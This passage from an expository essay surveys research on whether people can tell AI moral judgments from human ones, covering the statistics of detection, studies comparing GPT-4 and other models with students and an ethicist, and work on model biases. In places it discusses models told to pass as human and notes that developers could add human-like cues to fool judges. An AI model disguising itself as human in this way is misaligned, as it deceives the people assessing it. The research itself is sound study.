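Having the machine learn from examples doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a program has to forecast sun or rain for three days. There are eight possible sequences, and any forecasting method gets one of them entirely right and another entirely wrong. Averaged over all eight, every method does as well as tossing a coin. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner can do better than chance on new cases only if the world has some regularity and the learner's assumptions fit it.

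People depend on such assumptions too, so the theorem doesn't put machines at a disadvantage in general, but it does suggest how a machine might come to differ from people. A carer's assumptions come from a human body and upbringing, and a machine's come from its design and training. The two could agree about every case they have both met and still disagree about the next one. For example, a robot that has learned from cases where residents refused tablets might infer the rule that it should do what residents ask. A carer who had seen the same cases would know not to apply that rule when a resident asks for a third sleeping pill.

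Stenseke also gives a formula for how many examples a learner needs:

n = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(|H| ÷ δ)

Here ε is the error rate the designer will tolerate, δ is the chance that the learned rule has a higher error rate than that, and |H| is the number of rules the learner can choose from. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe each situation, and a rule says whether to act in each of the 1,024 possible combinations. If ε and δ are both 5%, about 14,000 examples are enough. With 20 facts, the figure is about 14.5 million, roughly a thousand times as many.

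Designers can lower the number of cases needed by considering only simple rules. MedEthEx managed with four cases because its builders had already reduced the dilemma to three duties and a short scale. They could do this for one kind of refusal, but the same three duties would be little help when two residents start a fight. The formula also assumes that there is one correct rule to learn. Getting a machine to match people is harder, because people give different answers to the same question.

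### How evidence builds up over several answers

Even if a machine answered every dilemma sensibly, a judge could still identify it from a series of answers. Suppose a judge sees one respondent's answers to a set of dilemmas, and the respondent is equally likely to be a person or the machine. If the judge knows how often people give each possible combination of answers, and how often the machine does, the best strategy is to guess whichever source gives the observed combination more often.

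The success of this ideal judge depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. For each possible combination of answers, take the difference between its probability from a person and its probability from the machine, ignoring the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(from a person) − P(from the machine)|

The distance is 0 if people and the machine give every combination equally often, and 1 if they never give the same combination. The ideal judge is right with probability

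½ + ½ × TV

If people split 70 to 30 on a dilemma and the machine always gives the majority answer, the probability of that answer is 0.7 for people and 1 for the machine. The probability of the minority answer is 0.3 for people and 0 for the machine. Both differences are 0.3, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3 and the judge is right 65% of the time.

Now add more dilemmas with the same split, and assume for the moment that each person's answers are independent of one another. The machine always gives the majority answer to all of them. A person does so with probability 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of dilemmas. The judge names the machine whenever all the answers are majority answers, and is wrong only if the respondent is a person who happened to give them all. The judge's accuracy is therefore

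1 − ½ × 0.7ⁿ

For ten dilemmas this is about 98.6%, because fewer than 3% of people would side with the majority all ten times.

| Number of dilemmas | Accuracy if people split 70 to 30 | Accuracy if people split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 83% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94% |

A machine that always gives the majority answer has a perfect record of good decisions if that answer is also the best one each time. A nursing home that wants good decisions can accept any reasonable choice, so each new case in which its robot chooses well is a further reason to trust it. In the Moral Turing Test, a perfect record over ten cases would be strong evidence that the respondent is a machine, because people sometimes depart from the majority answer.

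A real person's answers to different dilemmas are correlated, which can help the machine. If the same 30% of people took the minority side in every dilemma, the other 70% would side with the majority all ten times, just as the machine does. The judge would then be right 65% of the time, however many dilemmas there were. Real groups fall somewhere between this case and complete independence.

A machine that chose at random, in the same proportions as people, would solve the problem only if people's answers to different questions were independent. Suppose half of carers would both hide a tablet from a confused man and tell him his dead wife has gone to the shops, while the other half would do neither. A machine that tosses a separate coin for each question matches the human split on both. But people give only two of the four possible combinations of answers, each half the time, while the machine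 gives each of the four a quarter of the time. Each of the four probabilities differs by a quarter, which makes TV ½ and the judge's accuracy 75%.

The judge could only have guessed from either answer alone. When the judge has both, a respondent who would hide the tablet but not lie about the wife must be the machine, and one whose answers agree is twice as likely to be a person as the machine. With five dilemmas linked this way, the judge would be right about 97% of the time.

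For an ideal judge to be unable to tell a machine from a person, the machine would have to give every combination of answers as often as people do. Thirty yes-or-no dilemmas have over a billion possible combinations, too many for any survey to measure how common each one is, so designers would have to work out how people's answers to different dilemmas are related. Adding dilemmas can never make the ideal judge less accurate, because the judge can always ignore the extra answers.

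Real judges do worse than this, since they don't know the probabilities. The format of a test can also hide the pattern from them. Aharoni and colleagues did not let judges question the respondents, so judges couldn't follow up an answer with a related dilemma. They also picked the best human answer to each question separately, so the ten human answers didn't come from one person whose outlook a judge could check for consistency.

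But even a judge with a modest ability to tell machine from human can become much more accurate by seeing more answers. A judge who is right 65% of the time about single answers would be right about 89% of the time after seeing ten from the same respondent, if the judge formed an independent impression of each and combined them well. The gain would be smaller if the impressions weren't independent. For example, a judge who wrongly thinks long sentences are a sign of a human will probably make the same mistake ten times.

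### What language models change

Language models will answer almost any written scenario, so a judge can rarely expose one by asking about a situation its designers didn't plan for. Earlier systems failed that test immediately. MedEthEx could not assess a quarrel between residents, and Delphi would judge anything but sometimes gave a verdict that no sane person would give. With current models, the difficulty lies less in covering every situation than in matching the whole pattern of human answers.

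Small differences in how often a model gives each answer become easier to detect as the number of dilemmas grows. In the earlier example of preference training, 10% of carers would hide a tablet, but the trained model gives that answer only about 1.5% of the time. An ideal judge who saw one such answer would correctly tell the model from a carer about 54% of the time. With ten different dilemmas that had the same gap and independent answers, the judge would be right about 76% of the time, and with thirty, about 87%. Each of the model's answers would look normal on its own, but together they would show that the model hardly ever takes the minority side.

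Developers could tell a model to answer as one particular carer throughout a test, which should make its answers more consistent than if it answered as a different person each time. They would also have to choose these imaginary carers in realistic proportions, including the one in ten who would hide the tablet, and each would have to respond to an unfamiliar dilemma as similar real carers would. Nobody can check a billion combinations, so researchers can only compare models with people on samples of dilemmas, and a model that matches people on one sample may differ from them on the next.

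## Can people tell AI moral judgments from human ones, and which do they prefer?

The judges in experiments have known much less than an ideal judge would, and have mostly read short written answers. They have usually identified the machine more often than chance, but have still been wrong about 30% of the time or more. When they didn't know who had written an answer, they tended to like the machine's answers as much as the human ones, or slightly more. Most of the models tested date from 2022 to 2024 and are now several generations old.

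### GPT-4 against the best student answers

In one session, Aharoni and colleagues gave their 286 judges a version of the comparative MTT and then a source identification test. (The 299 in their abstract includes 13 people they excluded for failing attention or comprehension checks.) Every judge read the same ten pairs of passages about why an action was or was not wrong. One passage in each pair was GPT-4's first answer, and the other was the best answer from the 68 students.

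Five of the actions were moral transgressions, which usually harm somebody, such as shooting a dog or hitting a pizza delivery boy. The other five only broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In one moral scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that the man's intentions were wrong from the start and that he had robbed "a hard-working person", a detail the student seems to have made up. GPT-4 wrote that the man had violated the passer-by's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and that spending the money on drugs would continue "a cycle of addiction and harm".

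In the comparative test, the judges didn't know that a machine had written any of the answers. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and they could say they had no preference. Aharoni and colleagues counted each choice of GPT-4 as −1 and each choice of the student as +1, so a judge's total for a question could range from −10 to +10.

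| Question | Median total |
|---|---|
| Which is more intelligent? | −3 |
| Which is more rational? | −2 |
| Which do you agree with more? | −2 |
| Which is more trustworthy, more virtuous, fairer, or by a better person? (four questions) | −1 each |
| Which is more compassionate, less emotional or less biased? (three questions) | 0 each |
| Average of all ten | −1.4 |

GPT-4 did better than the students on seven questions and equally well on the other three, but its lead was small. A judge who chose GPT-4 in five pairs, the student in four and neither in the last would score −1 on that question. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect, but their measure mainly reflects how consistently the judges favoured GPT-4 rather than how strongly.

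Aharoni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 met the standard of the comparative MTT. Their test compared explanations, whereas the original version compares conduct. The students' answers were the best of a large batch, so GPT-4's win is more impressive, and a typical student would probably have lost by more. However, hardly anybody disputes that robbing a man at gunpoint is wrong, and both answers called it wrong. In cases this obvious, the judges were comparing two explanations of something they already believed, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do on a dilemma that divides people.

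Before mentioning computers, Aharoni and colleagues asked the judges who they thought had written the passages. Judges could choose high-school students, undergraduates, or philosophy graduate students, or name another source. Undergraduates got the most votes (153), and only seven people suggested a machine.

The judges then learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, saw the same pairs again and picked the chatbot's.

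| Action | Type | Judges who identified GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying on a shirt in a shop | Conventional | 82% |
| Wearing a T-shirt to a funeral | Conventional | 81% |
| Robbing a man at gunpoint | Moral | 79% |
| Charging a credit card | Moral | 77% |
| Hitting a pizza delivery boy | Moral | 75% |
| Eating with fingers in a restaurant | Conventional | 72% |
| A man wearing a skirt to the office | Conventional | 66% |
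| Eating in the boss's office | Conventional | 62% |
| Shooting a dog | Moral | 59% |
| Setting a fire | Moral | 58% |

Average accuracy was 71%, close to the 70% that Turing forecast for an average judge after five minutes of questioning, although these judges couldn't ask questions. Four in five judges were right about more than half of the pairs. Fewer than two in five would have been if they had all been guessing. Age, education, political views and recent experience with language models made no detectable difference.

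The judges had two advantages when they tried to identify the machine. Each had already answered a hundred questions about the passages, and they knew that exactly one passage in each pair came from a chatbot. Someone reading moral advice online has neither advantage, and is closer to the position the judges were in earlier, when only seven of them suspected a machine. Most of the judges had used language models very little, so people today would probably be quicker to suspect one.

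### What gave GPT-4 away

Length was one clue, since GPT-4's answers were about 25% longer on average. But a judge who always picked the longer answer as GPT-4's would have been wrong at least once, because GPT-4's answers ranged from 331 to 467 characters and the students' from 192 to 560.

Judges also mentioned tone in their written comments, where 68% said at least once that the machine's answer was more rational or less emotional. But they wrote these comments after learning that a chatbot was involved, and people who have just guessed "machine" may explain their guess using what they believe about machines. Aharoni and colleagues accept that such explanations are after the fact.

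Aharoni and colleagues are more interested in another explanation, that GPT-4's answers may have stood out because they were better. Their own results give some reason to doubt it. On a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores favor GPT-4, judges preferred its answers more strongly on moral transgressions (median −0.9) than on conventional ones (median −0.4). If quality had been the main clue, judges should have identified GPT-4 more often in the moral pairs, but they did so slightly less often, about 70% of the time against 73% in the conventional pairs. This suggests that style gave GPT-4 away more than quality did, though five actions of each type are too few to settle the matter.

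Style may also have helped GPT-4 win the ratings, as the published reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues. A smooth, well-organised paragraph could make readers think its author is intelligent and, once they are told that one author is a chatbot, could also make them suspect that this is the one. Aharoni and colleagues point out that style and content are hard to separate because word choice conveys part of the meaning. They suggest that a later experiment might compare moral responses in a form without words, such as drawings.

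They also compare GPT-4 with psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", because it did well on rationality and intelligence but not on compassion. The comparison is strained because GPT-4 was level with the students on compassion, and that result doesn't suggest the students were psychopaths.

### Against a professional ethicist

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-4o, against an expert instead of an undergraduate. Their 2025 paper, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared its advice with that of Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, there was no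 significant difference in how nuanced it seemed. Dillion and colleagues also compared a GPT model's moral justifications with those of a representative sample of Americans. Raters again preferred the model's, so the preference isn't limited to comparisons with philosophy students.

Meincke and colleagues noticed a possible flaw in the contest with Appiah. GPT-4o may have been trained on some of his answers, because its training data overlapped at least partly in time with his columns. For their own comparison, they chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of the GPT-4 version they used.

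Researchers divided 187 judges into two groups. One group read a single piece of advice at a time, without knowing its source, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored an estimated 0.11 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48), so neither source was clearly ahead. The other group saw both pieces of advice side by side and chose the more useful one, picking GPT-4's 57% of the time.

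Lay people chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time, the academics and clergy 55.5% and business students 51.3%. Only the lay people's figure differed significantly from an even split. The people with more training in difficult decisions may have been less impressed with GPT-4, but there were too few of them to be sure.

Advice can seem useful and still be wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of these contests because the column's questions are so difficult. Readers have no correct answer to check against on a hard question, so they may prefer whichever advice is easier to follow. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a researcher named Maier similarly warns about the GPT-4o result that compelling advice is not necessarily sound. Maier's team found that language models had a systematic bias between answering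 "yes" and "no" that people don't have. A reader can't detect this bias from one well-argued answer.

A model may also have learned what mature moral reasoning sounds like without reasoning that way. Kasat, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* by classifying more than 600 answers from 13 models according to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development and comparing them across models and dilemmas. The judges in the contests with Appiah saw only the advice, so their ratings can't distinguish good reasoning from a good imitation of it.

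Meincke and colleagues cite earlier work in which people could not distinguish ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of several professional sources, including Appiah's column, The Ethicist, and liked ChatGPT's better. This seems to conflict with the 71% in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, but the human writers were very different. Professional columnists and language models both write organised, polished prose, which first-year students usually don't. If that explains the different results, people may find it harder to tell a machine from an expert than from an ordinary person, even when the machine's moral views are no closer to the expert's.

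### One answer at a time, across 60 scenarios

Garcia and colleagues tested ordinary answers on a much wider range of situations. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5, the older text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003. Each model answered every scenario 30 times. Every answer was a yes or no with a short reason. Some scenarios posed non-moral questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, in which somebody does harm from a distance, such as by diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. There were also personal dilemmas, in which the harm is direct, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

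A new group of 230 people then judged the answers one at a time. Each person read about 46 answers, roughly half of them from a machine, and earned a small bonus for each one they correctly identified as human or machine. They also said whether they agreed with the decision and whether they agreed with the reason.

Judges were right 64% of the time with the older GPT-3.5 model and 71% with the newer one. Aharoni and colleagues' judges also scored 71%, but they compared pairs of answers, which is easier than identifying single ones. The sensitivity index, d′, accounts for this difference. Assuming that judges didn't favour either label, d′ is about 0.7 for the older model, 1.1 for the newer one and 0.8 for GPT-4 in Aharoni and colleagues' study. GPT-4 was about as hard to recognise as the older GPT-3.5 and harder than the newer one, although the scenarios and the human writers were different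 too.

Judges found the newer model easier to identify, probably because it was more pedantic. Both models tended to begin by repeating the question, so that "Is it appropriate to do this?" produced "It is not appropriate to do this because...", and judges came to treat the word "appropriate" as a sign of AI. When asked about leaving an injured man by the roadside to protect your car's leather upholstery, the newer model replied that human life matters more than possessions. A person would probably have stopped there, but the model added that helping was a moral responsibility, and that the mess would be inconvenient but ruined seats were "a small price to pay".

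With the newer model, judges were also more accurate on moral scenarios than on non-moral ones. People give longer and more varied reasons for not pushing a stranger off a bridge than for delaying a purchase, which may give a judge more clues. Garcia and colleagues had excluded answers that didn't commit to yes or no, 58 from one set and 180 from the other, so judges never saw these answers, which might have helped them tell people from machines.

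Disguising the older model's answers made them harder to detect. Judges still took typos as a sign of a person, even though typos were now about equally common in human and machine answers. They also took "I" as a sign of a person, correctly, because people still used it more. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar tendency among chatbot users, who see a model as more human when it expresses emotions and personal opinions, particularly in moral advice. A developer could easily exploit this tendency to help a machine pass.

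Judges were also wrong about how machines decide. They took words such as "save" and "lives" as signs of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to add up costs and benefits. The models did use such words more often, but they were no more likely than people to approve sacrificing one person to save several. In the personal dilemmas, the newer model approved fewer of these sacrifices than people did.

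Both people and models approved of sacrifices more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. The gap, measured in standard deviations, was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for the older model and 12.11 for the newer one. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the study, described the models' greater sensitivity as a misalignment with human judgment. The newer model's gap is so large partly because it gave much the same answers on all 30 runs, while the 30 people differed a good deal from one another. Judges saw unrelated answers one by one, so they could not use this uniformity, though a judge who could read all 60 answers from one respondent might have been able to.

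### Agreeing with an answer and believing that a person wrote it

Garcia and colleagues then compared how often judges agreed with human answers and with machine answers, grouping the answers once by who wrote them and once by who the judges thought wrote them. The table combines the results for the two undisguised models and gives each difference in standard deviations.

| Type of scenario | By actual source, judges agreed more with | By believed source, judges agreed more with |
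|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Human answers (0.58) | Answers they thought were human (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma | Neither | Answers they thought were human (0.31) |
| Personal dilemma | Machine answers (0.49) | Answers they thought were human (0.50) |

In personal dilemmas, then, judges agreed more with the machine's answers and also more with answers they believed came from people. Both were possible because judges often misidentified the source. Suppose judges read 100 human answers and 100 machine answers and identify 70 of each correctly. The invented figures below show how many answers in each group they agree with.

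| | Judge says "human" | Judge says "machine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 42 of 70 | 8 of 30 | 50 of 100 |
| Machine answers | 25 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 60 of 100 |
| Total | 67 of 100 | 43 of 100 | |

These judges agree with more of the machine's answers (60%) than the human ones (50%), but they also agree with more of the answers they think are human (67%) than those they think are a machine's (43%). They often mistake machine answers they agree with for human ones.

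Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI and explain it by loyalty to one's own group, in this case humans. On their account, judges who think a machine wrote an answer become less willing to agree with it. But judges could equally dislike an answer first and then guess that a machine wrote it. For example, a judge repelled by a reason for pushing somebody off a bridge may decide that only a machine could have written it. The judges gave their opinion and their guess about the same answer without being told its source, so the experiment can't show which came first, and both effects may have occurred.

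The evidence that people prefer the machine in personal dilemmas is also weaker than the evidence for the bias. The preference was significant for the newer model but not for the older one. When Garcia and colleagues disguised the older model's answers, judges showed no preference either way. The researchers take this as a sign that people had liked the quality of the language. But the disguise also limited each answer to 120 characters, which is barely enough to give one reason and too short to answer the obvious objection as well, so people may instead have liked the arguments that were cut.

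### What a label does

Meincke and colleagues' main experiment tested whether knowing the source changes what people prefer. They randomly assigned 642 people to three groups and gave each person five of the dilemmas from Appiah's column.

One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. A second group read Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, correctly labeled, and chose Appiah's as the more useful 53.2% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and chose Appiah's 46.3% of the time.

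The labels therefore lowered GPT-4's share of choices by about seven percentage points, enough to turn a narrow win into a narrow loss. Since the two groups read the same texts and answered the same question, this is much better evidence of a bias than the correlation in Garcia and colleagues' data. The bias was fairly weak, though. If the results carry over, the labels would shift a net total of about seven choices in 100, with any other changes cancelling out.

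It isn't clear that people were penalizing the machine. They had to choose one piece of advice over the other, and they might have favored Appiah for being human or an expert. Garcia and colleagues cite research on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, that supports this possibility. When readers learned who had written what, the gap between human and AI work narrowed, but their opinion of the AI work stayed the same.

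The much larger drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to people seeing how good the advice was. That probably explains much of it, but they also asked the two groups different questions. People who saw no advice said whom they would like to hear from, while the others said which text was more useful. Someone might find a chatbot's text useful and still prefer to take a family quarrel to a person. Aharoni and colleagues' judges had just rated GPT-4's answers above the students', yet their average willingness to ask an AI for moral advice was only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

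In a comparative MTT, judges shouldn't know or guess the source while they are rating. Removing the labels only partly prevents this, because judges who suspect that a machine is involved will look for it. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, judges correctly identified the source of undisguised answers about two-thirds of the time. Aharoni and colleagues avoided most of the problem by collecting the ratings before they mentioned computers, but that will be harder to repeat now that people expect to encounter chatbot text.

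### Newer models, and models told to pass as human

Two of these papers appeared in 2026 but report older experiments. Meincke and colleagues collected their first set of ratings in the autumn of 2023. Garcia and colleagues' judges took part between February and May 2024 and read answers from models that were already out of date. Garcia and colleagues warn that both the detection rates and the preference for machine answers in personal dilemmas need retesting. They expect the bias against answers people believe came from a machine to last longest, because they think it depends on people's attitudes and not on any particular model.

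Better models could be either easier or harder to identify. They can follow an instruction to sound like a tired nurse more convincingly, but without one they may write even more polished answers than GPT-4 did. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a hint of what happens without such an instruction. Their judges picked out GPT-5's answer from a pair with a d′ of 0.77, which corresponds to being right about 71% of the time, the same rate as for GPT-4. The questions were not moral ones, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that newer models are automatically harder to identify.

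Telling a model to pass as human makes far more difference. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges identified GPT-4.5 in 64% of games when it had no persona, but in only 27% when it was told to play a slangy teenager. Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4 no such instruction, and they say judges might fail more often if a model were trying to imitate a person. Their 71% is best read as a measure of how recognisable GPT-4 was when it had not been told to pass as human.

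That result does not necessarily apply to moral questions, because the judges in that test mostly made small talk. Very short answers work well when the question is about video games. If asked why it is wrong to rob a man at gunpoint, the same persona might write "idk he could've died". That would pass for a teenager's answer, but if judges were choosing the more intelligent or trustworthy answer, it would probably lose to GPT-4's usual one, and perhaps to the student's. The instruction that helps a machine avoid identification could therefore make it lose the comparative test. Garcia and colleagues found a milder effect of this kind when they disguised the machine's answers, which became harder to detect but lost their advantage in personal dilemmas.

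Judges in the moral experiments could not ask questions. A judge who could might add that the robber had a sick child, or that the victim was a drug dealer, and see whether the respondent's view changed in a way that made sense. Aharoni and colleagues expect conversation to give judges more chances to tell people from machines. But judges in the fifteen-minute games had plenty of chances with GPT-5 and still identified it only 41% of the time. To find out which effect is stronger, experimenters would have to give a current model a persona and let judges ask it prepared moral questions and follow up on its answers.

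## Do AI systems make the same decisions as people across many situations?

Researchers can compare moral decisions without the influence of writing style by giving language models and people the same scenarios and counting the choices each group makes. Models usually make the same choice as people when nearly everyone agrees. They differ more when people are divided or every option does some harm, and their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

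### Which lives a driverless car should spare

The largest set of human answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable accident. It collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios vary nine features, such as the characters' ages and whether they are crossing legally. Each feature's score shows how much it changes the chance of being spared. A score of 0.6 for humans over pets means that people spared humans about 80% of the time and pets about 20%. A negative score would mean that they spared pets more often.

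*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models and found that they broadly shared people's priorities but were more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models, most of which responded to at least 10,000 scenarios.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
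|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but its preferences were stronger. When choosing between humans and pets, people spared the humans 80% of the time and GPT-4 did so more than 95% of the time. Other models had some preferences opposite to people's. Claude 3 Opus and two related models favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.4), and people of low status over people of high status (−0.3, against 0.3 for humans). The difference over status would help a judge in the MTT identify the machine, even though many readers would think better of a machine that doesn't share the public's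 preference for high-status people.

Larger models come closer to the average human decisions, but the improvement is slow. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto combined the nine scores into a single distance from the human average and measured it for 75 model versions. The distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially if they were small. Size accounted for only about half of the variation in distance. Because the distance is measured from an average, a model could match people on all nine scores without deciding as any actual person does.

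Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. The Moral Machine tests above used the "Case" labels, but the characters vary from scenario to scenario, so a tendency to pick one label should mostly pull the scores towards zero. It is therefore a poor explanation of GPT-4's extreme scores, but it could make other models' preferences look weaker than they are.

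### Sacrifice and doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with people. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same 22 dilemmas as the models. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When doing the most good meant breaking a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction over action. They also showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, which is a tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

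Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in two further studies, with 474 and 491 people. The second used everyday conflicts adapted from the website Reddit, so the bias also appears in more ordinary situations. Garcia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 also exaggerated a human tendency, the reluctance to do harm directly. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably causes the bias they found. That is plausible, because preference training can exaggerate people's preferences.

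A model can also decline to choose. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered in earlier studies. Occasionally a model replied that, as an AI, it had no moral preferences, and the experimenters told it to pick an option anyway. The published comparison contains an ordinary choice in these cases, although a judge who saw the first reply would have identified the machine at once.

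Someone who chooses not to act may prefer inaction itself or the outcome it leads to. To tell these preferences apart, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 218 scenarios in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road. The first version asks whether to tell a waiting friend to put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Someone who answers no to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so their answers are consistent only in not intervening.

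| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In the model names, "12B" means 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model said no to both versions less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often, but it often made the opposite mistake of intervening in both. When Lee and colleagues asked models to state a moral principle before answering, omission bias fell on average, though some answers changed to yes for both versions. Asking models to argue against their first answer increased the bias.

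These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The models averaged about 30% on those scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios. Lee and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models do worse than people. In every question, answering "no" also meant doing nothing, so a model that tended to say no would get the same score as one that was reluctant to act.

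### When the wording changes the answer

Cheung and colleagues found that most of their models tended to say no, and that people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias answers no to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar bias in an earlier generation of models. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

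Newer models have related problems, but the cause varies. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 1.35 million times in all. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, varied the order of the answers, and sometimes replaced yes and no with A and B.

When "yes" was printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the option with the better overall result 91 percentage points less often if "yes" stood for that option than if "no" did. Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word and 21 to its position. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the gap by about 70 points. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no net bias on the same test, presumably because its preference for agreeing with the question offset its preference for the word "no". When A and B stood for the verdicts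 instead, it chose an option 42 points more often if that meant agreeing with the question, however the question was phrased.

Huang then let the models answer in their own words. A second model read the replies and found a clear decision in nearly all of them. These decisions also correlated strongly with the models' separate ratings of each option (median 0.87). So these models have fairly stable preferences that a yes-or-no question can hide. Anyone comparing their decisions with people's should collect free answers, or at least ask each question both ways.

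Models' moral verdicts also depend on how the story is told. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one model rewrite 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four other models judged the posts. Trivial edits, such as a different weather detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models judged an identical post again. Retelling the same events in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.

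The instructions had an even larger effect. In a smaller test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models each case three ways, asking for the verdict before the explanation, asking for it afterwards, and giving no instructions. A model reached the same verdict all three times in 35.7% of cases. They balanced the test across the four main kinds of verdict, so it probably contained more difficult cases than the forum does. People didn't judge the rewritten posts, and they might also be swayed by who tells a story. To match people in the MTT, a model would have to be swayed by the same retellings about as often as they are.

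### Which facts change the decision

Some changes to a scenario ought to affect the moral decision. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) give the example of a law-abiding person who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might for their own child. They added one of three things to a dilemma about breaking a moral rule: an explicit statement of the good it would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and 132 people on 20 of those dilemmas.

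Adding a close relationship, vivid suffering or stated benefits made both people and models more willing to break the rule. For people, a close relationship had the largest effect (12.2 percentage points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3). The average across models had the opposite order, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded most to suffering and relationships.

A model that agrees with people about the original dilemmas doesn't necessarily change its answers where they do. GPT-4o mini matched the human majority, or the lack of one, in 65% of the original dilemmas. A small model called OpenHermes did so in only 35%, yet its responses to benefits and suffering followed the human pattern more closely. The survey is too small to support much confidence in such rankings. On average, no more than about 33 people can have judged each version of a dilemma, so the measured share who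 would break the rule could easily be off by 15 percentage points, more than the shifts Sauter and Schirmer were measuring. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would have scored well below a perfect correlation.

### The spread of human answers

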